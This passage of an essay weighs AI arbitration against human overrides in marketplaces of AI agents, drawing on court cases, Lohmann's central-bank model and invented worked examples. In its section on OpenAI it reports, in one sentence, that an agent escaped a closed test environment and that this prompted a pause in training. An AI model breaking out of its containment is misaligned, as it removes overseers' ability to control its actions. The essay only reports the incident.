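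Consumer Finance Monitor describes two ways this could happen. A company can ratify a deal its agent had no authority to make, for instance by knowingly keeping the goods, and it is then bound by that deal. When an agent repeats one error in thousands of deals, the victims may also be able to sue together. If 10,000 buyers each lost $40, hardly any would sue alone, but a joint claim would be worth $400,000.

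McCormack's association sells arbitration, so it benefits if companies worry about courts. The prediction is still plausible, because a rule making an AI panel's decisions final cannot stop a judge from hearing a claim by someone who never accepted the rule.

### No humans

GenLayer's founders argue for leaving humans out. According to Unchained, Albert Castellana learned how slow and expensive the legal system was after StakeHound, a company he previously ran, lost $150 million when a custodian misplaced two keys. He argues that trade between agents cannot grow without its own way of settling disputes, because nobody can send an agent to jail. His co-founder David Riudor told COIN360 that "machine-speed money needs machine-speed adjudication". In DL News' *A conversation with David Riudor, founding member of GenLayer*, he says that small disputes are rarely worth taking to court, but that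 cheap AI rulings would make them worth pursuing.

The argument from volume is a good one for very small disputes. If a person could review each dispute in five minutes, a million a year would occupy about 50 full-time reviewers. At $50 an hour, that comes to about $4 a dispute, which is reasonable for a $500 contract but far more than a ten-cent data query is worth.

Riudor's other argument, that GenLayer will replace "emotionally biased human decision-making" with impartial AI, is weaker because AI models can favour one side of a contract and often make the same mistakes as each other. If every validator misreads an unusual term, nobody inside the system can correct them. The time limit for challenging a result could also be a problem. Riudor described a 30-minute window, which an owner who was asleep would miss, though GenLayer was still on a private test network then.

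He also wants the GenLayer Foundation to disappear within five years and leave the system to its community. So even the founders seem to expect people to govern the rules while AI models decide the cases.

Gandall and colleagues also want AI to decide disputes, but they rely on courts to enforce the results. They accept that nobody will put a single AI in charge of the federal courts, so they begin with private contracts, where American law lets the parties design their own arbitration. They tested their AI arbitrator on 100 invented cases and found no hallucinations, no incomplete answers and two ungrounded sources. However, they sell the arbitrator they tested, and a well-sourced opinion can still reach the wrong result.

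Their longer-term idea is a system that tells people in advance how it would rule. Their product doesn't offer this, partly because they are unsure whether advising one side beforehand would count as "partiality", for which a court can cancel an award. So even enthusiasts have to take account of the courts' power to cancel an AI arbitrator's decision.

### When a few people control the override

OpenAI's leaders seem to take the opposite view. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They want AI labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to loosen those limits only as safeguards improve.

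Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. OpenAI reports that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

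Someone could agree with all of this and still let an AI panel settle $40 disputes, as long as people could change the panel or close it. But "humanity's control" also has to mean control by particular humans. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that Altman worries a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI. OpenAI has also written that it does not want power concentrated "among a few companies, governments, or individuals". Such power could collect in a company that builds leading models, among other places.

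A human override in an agent institution carries the same danger. AgentCity's panel can freeze agents and amend the constitution. If a majority of its members secretly worked for one large trader, they could freeze rival agents as suspicious, wait for the remaining agents to pass the rules they wanted, and then amend the constitution to let themselves choose their successors. Each step would use a power the panel already has. The power to freeze agents would be valuable even by itself, because an owner losing $500 a day might pay to have a freeze lifted.

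Requiring several people to agree to an override makes it harder to abuse, but also harder to use in an emergency. In the following example, seven people hold the override. Each independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt and an 80% chance of answering an emergency call.

| Signatures needed | Chance that corrupt members could act alone | Chance that enough members answer in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
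| 1 | 52% | Over 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 97% |
| 7 | One in ten million | 21% |

Four signatures look like a good compromise here, but only if the members are independent. If one company employs all seven and there is a 10% chance that it corrupts them together, the risk is 10% however many signatures are required.

Dividing the powers would help more. The people who can freeze agents should not also be able to amend the constitution or choose the panel's members, and a freeze should expire after a few days unless a separate body renews it. Anyone harmed should be able to go to an outside court that the panel doesn't appoint or pay.

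Leaving humans out would not remove the danger. GenLayer uses delegated proof-of-stake, in which token owners assign their tokens to the operators who run validators. A rich group could buy influence over who judges without holding any office.

### Courts that cancel only some awards

Limiting an override to a few grounds can keep it from applying to every decision. American courts already treat arbitration this way. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, a court must confirm an award unless it finds a serious defect, such as fraud, corruption, evident partiality or an arbitrator who exceeded his powers. The court can also correct an obvious miscalculation, but the Act does not list an ordinary mistake about the law as a reason to overturn an award.

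In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), which FindLaw reproduces, the Supreme Court decided whether parties can add to that list. Mattel had rented a factory site from Hall Street, and tests found an industrial solvent in the well water. The two companies asked an arbitrator to decide who should pay for the clean-up, and agreed that a judge would correct any legal error. The arbitrator found for Mattel because he thought a state drinking-water law concerned health, not the environment. A judge ruled this an error, and the arbitrator then changed the award in Hall Street's favour.

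The Supreme Court held that parties who use the Act's fast procedure have to accept its list. Justice David Souter reasoned that wider review could turn arbitration into a prelude to a long court case. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, saying the Court was refusing to enforce a reasonable, fairly negotiated agreement. The ruling left open whether state law might allow broader review. Two firms that wanted a human to correct an AI panel's legal errors could probably avoid the problem by adding a human arbitrator as a second stage of the arbitration.

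Recent cases test how these grounds apply when an arbitrator uses AI. In April 2025 a customer of the games company Valve asked a federal court to cancel an award against him, arguing that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* reports that the arbitrator issued the 29-page award only 15 days after the final briefs, over the winter holidays, and that it allegedly contained facts from outside the record. Some of the evidence was weak, such as a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) where the customer's lawyers cite ChatGPT's opinion that AI had written one of the paragraphs.

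The court dismissed the case in December 2025 without deciding whether the arbitrator had done anything wrong. The dispute raised no question of federal law and involved less than the $75,000 otherwise needed for the court to hear it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). Most disputes between shopping agents would fall far below that threshold, so the agents' owners would usually have to try a state court.

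In April 2026 a Canadian court cancelled an arbitration award, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). An arbitrator in Quebec had dismissed a C$1.2 million claim as too late, citing legal authorities that didn't exist. The court cancelled the award because he had improperly delegated his decision to AI. It refused to cancel it for legal error, which isn't a permitted ground there. The arbitrator maintains that he wrote the reasoning himself and used AI only to add authorities, which he didn't check. The parties had to start again with a new arbitrator more than eight months after the award.

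An American court might have let that award stand. Bloomberg Government quotes the law professor David Horton, who doubts that an invented citation would be enough to overturn an award under the Federal Arbitration Act, since courts generally can't examine an arbitrator's reasoning.

The objection about delegation is also much weaker if the parties openly chose an AI panel, because no human arbitrator has handed over work he was appointed to do. Milo (2026) draws this distinction in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*. The South African judge Ingrid Opperman wrote in July 2026 that judicial authority "must remain human", but Milo thinks parties to an arbitration can agree to give AI a larger role if they know what they are accepting.

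Their agreement may not make an AI panel's award enforceable in every country. In Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Are AI-Assisted Awards Enforceable Under the New York Convention?* (2026), three specialists agree that consent matters a great deal but has limits, and they differ on what those limits are. The arbitrator Sophie Nappert thinks consent cannot override a country's public policy. Federico Ast, the head of Kleros, thinks courts should not use public policy to second-guess experienced parties who gave genuine, informed consent before the dispute. The law professor Pietro Ortolani notes that some laws may forbid parties to leave the whole decision to a machine, and leaves open whether a court could then refuse to enforce the award. The Convention's text does not expressly require a human arbitrator, but Dutch law does, and Mayer Brown reports that French law does too.

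Lawmakers may widen these differences. California's SB 574 would generally prohibit arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI, according to a California Assembly analysis. The American Arbitration Association opposed the bill. It still included a ban on delegating decisions as it neared enactment, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances*. Law360's *Newsom Signs New AI Worker Protections, Atty Limits* reports that California's governor has signed a group of AI laws, including limits on the use of AI in legal practice.

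These rules give tribunals a reason to have a human sign every award. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator drafts awards in small construction cases, and a human arbitrator reviews and issues them. The association says this shortens a case from 60–75 days to 30–45. But a signature adds little if the arbitrator barely reads the draft. Ast argues that a court could refuse to enforce an award if the parties expected a human's judgment and got only a signature, because that is not what they agreed to.

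Escrow changes which party has to go to court. After an ordinary arbitration, a winner whose opponent won't pay has to ask a judge to enforce the award. If software releases the money as soon as an AI panel rules, the winner already has it, and the loser has to sue to get it back. A law that makes AI awards unenforceable would then do little for a loser who cannot afford to sue.

An agent institution could copy the narrow approach by letting humans cancel a ruling only if someone forged evidence, one side had no chance to respond, the panel decided a question nobody had asked, or someone had tampered with its models. This would keep most rulings final and give a corrupt reviewer fewer excuses to interfere. But if a panel got 20 of 1,000 rulings wrong and only two involved such defects, the other 18 errors would stand. Narrow review also misses gradual drift, as with the delivery limit, so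 it suits individual rulings better than rules.

### An override that costs something

Another approach is to allow overrides for any reason but attach a penalty to each one. The economist Susanne Lohmann analysed this in a 1992 model of a central bank. A government may want low inflation but be tempted to allow a little more to create jobs. People expect this and raise wages and prices in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the jobs. The government can solve this by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but she will do too little to protect jobs in a severe shock.

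In Lohmann's model, the government can override the banker but loses a fixed *c* units if it does. When the banker's inflation rate is *d* percentage points from the one the government wants, the government loses *d*² units, so it overrides her only if *d*² is greater than *c*. If *c* is 4, she can stay up to two points away. After a small shock, when she would like to be one point away, she sets the rate she prefers. After a large one, when she would like to be five points away, she moves to within two points to avoid an override. The threat is enough that the government in the model never has to use its power.

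The best arrangement makes overriding the banker difficult but possible. If there is no difficulty, she has no real independence and people expect high inflation again, but if overriding her is impossible, nobody can make her respond to a disaster.

An agent marketplace could have a similar problem with promises to its traders. Suppose its rules guarantee that a data licence lasts a year, but the human panel can break licences and considers only the immediate gain. Twelve times a year, breaking a licence would gain the marketplace $2,000 at once but lose it $5,000 in later business, because buyers would trust licences less. Once every five years, a licensed dataset turns out to contain stolen medical records, and breaking the licence saves $300,000.

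If overriding is free, the panel breaks licences in both situations, and the marketplace gains an average of $24,000 a year. If overriding is impossible, the gain is zero. If each override costs $20,000, the panel acts only in emergencies, and the gain is $56,000. Any cost between $2,000 and $300,000 would limit the panel to emergencies, and the lowest cost in that range is best.

The panel must not be able to waive the cost for itself. A payment to everyone who relied on the cancelled decision would work if it came from the panel's own budget, though a rich member might be willing to pay it to help a friend. Requirements for extra signatures and published reasons would be harder to get around with money. The threat of being overruled may also have less effect in a marketplace than in Lohmann's model. A central banker understands that the government may overrule her, but an AI panel may not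 adjust its rulings in response to that threat unless someone has trained or instructed it to.

### Rules that are harder to change

A marketplace can also make some rules harder to change than others. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, proposes two tiers of rules and illustrates them with an office building on a hot afternoon. An ordinary rule keeps rooms between 21 and 26 degrees, and the tenants' agent may raise the upper limit by one degree in return for payment. An entrenched rule caps the temperature at 28 degrees to protect people who have no part in the negotiation. Changing that cap requires notice, the consent of every class of party, and a human's approval.

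In the example, the electricity grid's agent asks the building to use less power, and the building's agent proposes reducing cooling. Software predicts a peak of 27.5 degrees, give or take 1.2. Because the temperature could reach 28.7, the software blocks the plan and the building keeps to its normal schedule. The agent then offers a milder plan with a worst case of 27.9 degrees, which the software accepts 47 seconds after the grid's request. If the agent thought the refusal was wrong, its side could appeal to human adjudicators. The figures are illustrative, but the example shows how people can control the limits without approving each decision.

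To decide which tier a rule belongs in, Ghoroghi adapts a test that James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed in 1962. It compares the harm that absent people could suffer if the rule were easy to change with the burden of making it hard to change. Ghoroghi uses the worst case for each, because nobody can put reliable probabilities on the distant future. Suppose requiring everyone's consent could cost a marketplace up to $20,000 in delay. If a bad delivery limit could cost absent buyers at most $5,000 before someone fixed it, agents should be free to change the limit. If a bad membership rule could cost excluded owners $2 million, it belongs in the entrenched tier.

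Ghoroghi also points out that wrongly blocking a plan is harder to detect than wrongly allowing one. If the software allows a plan that overheats the building, thermometers will show it, but a blocked plan never runs. The same applies to a human veto, since traders will blame reviewers for approving a harmful rule but may never learn about a good rule the reviewers blocked. Reviewers who want to avoid criticism will therefore tend to block too much.

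### Four cases

Whether a human should have final authority depends on how much is at stake, whether people can undo a mistake, whether everyone affected has consented, and whether the reviewer knows something the agents don't. The table applies these questions to four invented cases.

| Case | Stakes | Reversible? | Everyone consented? | Reviewer knows more? | Last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
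| $40 delivery dispute | Low | Yes | Usually | Rarely | AI panel |
| Freeze on a hospital's agents | Very high | Not if it harms a patient | No | Yes, hospital staff do | Humans on call |
| Change in who may vote | High | With difficulty | No | Not necessarily | People answerable to everyone affected |
| Conflict between principals | Depends on the contract | Usually, by payment | Yes, if no outsiders are affected | Sometimes | The forum they chose |

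Human review of the $40 dispute would probably waste money, even if the reviewer never made a mistake. If 14% of appealed rulings are wrong, as in the earlier example, correcting them saves an average of $5.60 per appeal, while AgentCity assumes a review costs $12.50. Review would pay for itself only if about 31% of appealed rulings were wrong. The marketplace should still have people check a sample. Reviewing 500 out of 100,000 rulings would cost $6,250 and should reveal whether the error rate had risen from 2% to 5%. Someone who believes that everyone deserves a human hearing could object to checking only a sample, as could a buyer who needs the $40 for food. They might accept a rule that lets the losing party pay for a human review and refunds the fee if the ruling is overturned.

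Suppose a train crash leads a hospital's agents to order ten times the usual amount of blood, and the marketplace's monitoring system freezes the agents. The doctor on duty knows about the crash, but the monitoring system has no information about it. A court would be far too slow, so the hospital should be able to release specified supplies at once, while an independent reviewer checks within the hour whether someone has hijacked the agents. Routine orders should continue meanwhile. To discourage careless use, the rules could require the hospital to explain each release afterwards and pay for any resulting loss. If the hospital and the reviewer still disagree after that hour, people could reasonably differ over which should prevail, because the hospital knows its patients' needs but its staff may be the last to realise that someone has taken over their system.

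In the third case, the freight council votes 40 to 20 to raise the membership deposit from $2,000 to $50,000, which forces out 15 small owners. Those owners can no longer vote to reverse the change, and many of the remaining members benefit from it. An AI panel could confirm that the count was correct, but that would not make the result fair. The deposit rule belongs in the entrenched tier, and whoever approves changes to it should answer to small owners as well as large ones. Override holders should not be able to change it alone, since controlling membership is the easiest way to keep power.

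If every class of owner had to consent and only large carriers had founded the council, they could use their veto to keep small ones out forever. Someone who mainly fears a takeover might accept that risk, but someone who thinks the founding was unfair would want a court or a broader vote to be able to open the membership.

Finally, suppose a publisher's agent licenses an archive to a software company's agent for $200,000. The publisher says the licence lasts a year, and the company says it is permanent. Each knows what it intended, but neither should decide the case, so they should use whatever forum they agreed on beforehand. By Gandall and colleagues' prices, an ordinary arbitration costs $90,000 more than using their AI. To justify this in a $200,000 dispute, a human arbitrator would have to be right 45 percentage points more often, which is impossible if the AI is right 88% of the time.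 In a $2 million dispute, 4.5 points would be enough, and a human who could ask both sides why they chose an unusual term might achieve that. If the archive includes work whose authors never agreed to license it, those authors can still go to court.

It is harder to decide what should happen if the two companies chose no forum. Today their dispute would usually go to court. Someone who values access to justice might prefer a cheap AI ruling by default, with a right to go to court afterwards, while someone who worries about pressure on weaker parties would want an AI ruling to bind only those who had chosen it.

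### Where reasonable people would still differ

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether harmful agent rules or human abuse of the override is the greater danger. Suppose that each year there is a 4% chance that agents adopt a rule that would cost traders $500,000 and that only a human override could stop, and a 1% chance that the people holding the override abuse it and cost traders $2 million. Each danger then costs $20,000 a year on average, so the override would be worth keeping only if the chance of abuse were below 1%. Agent institutions are too new for anyone to know these probabilities.

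Better figures would not settle every disagreement. Some people would keep a human in charge of who may vote even if an AI panel had a better record, because they think a community should make that decision for itself. Others would accept whichever arrangement did the least harm, so a few years of published rulings could change their minds.
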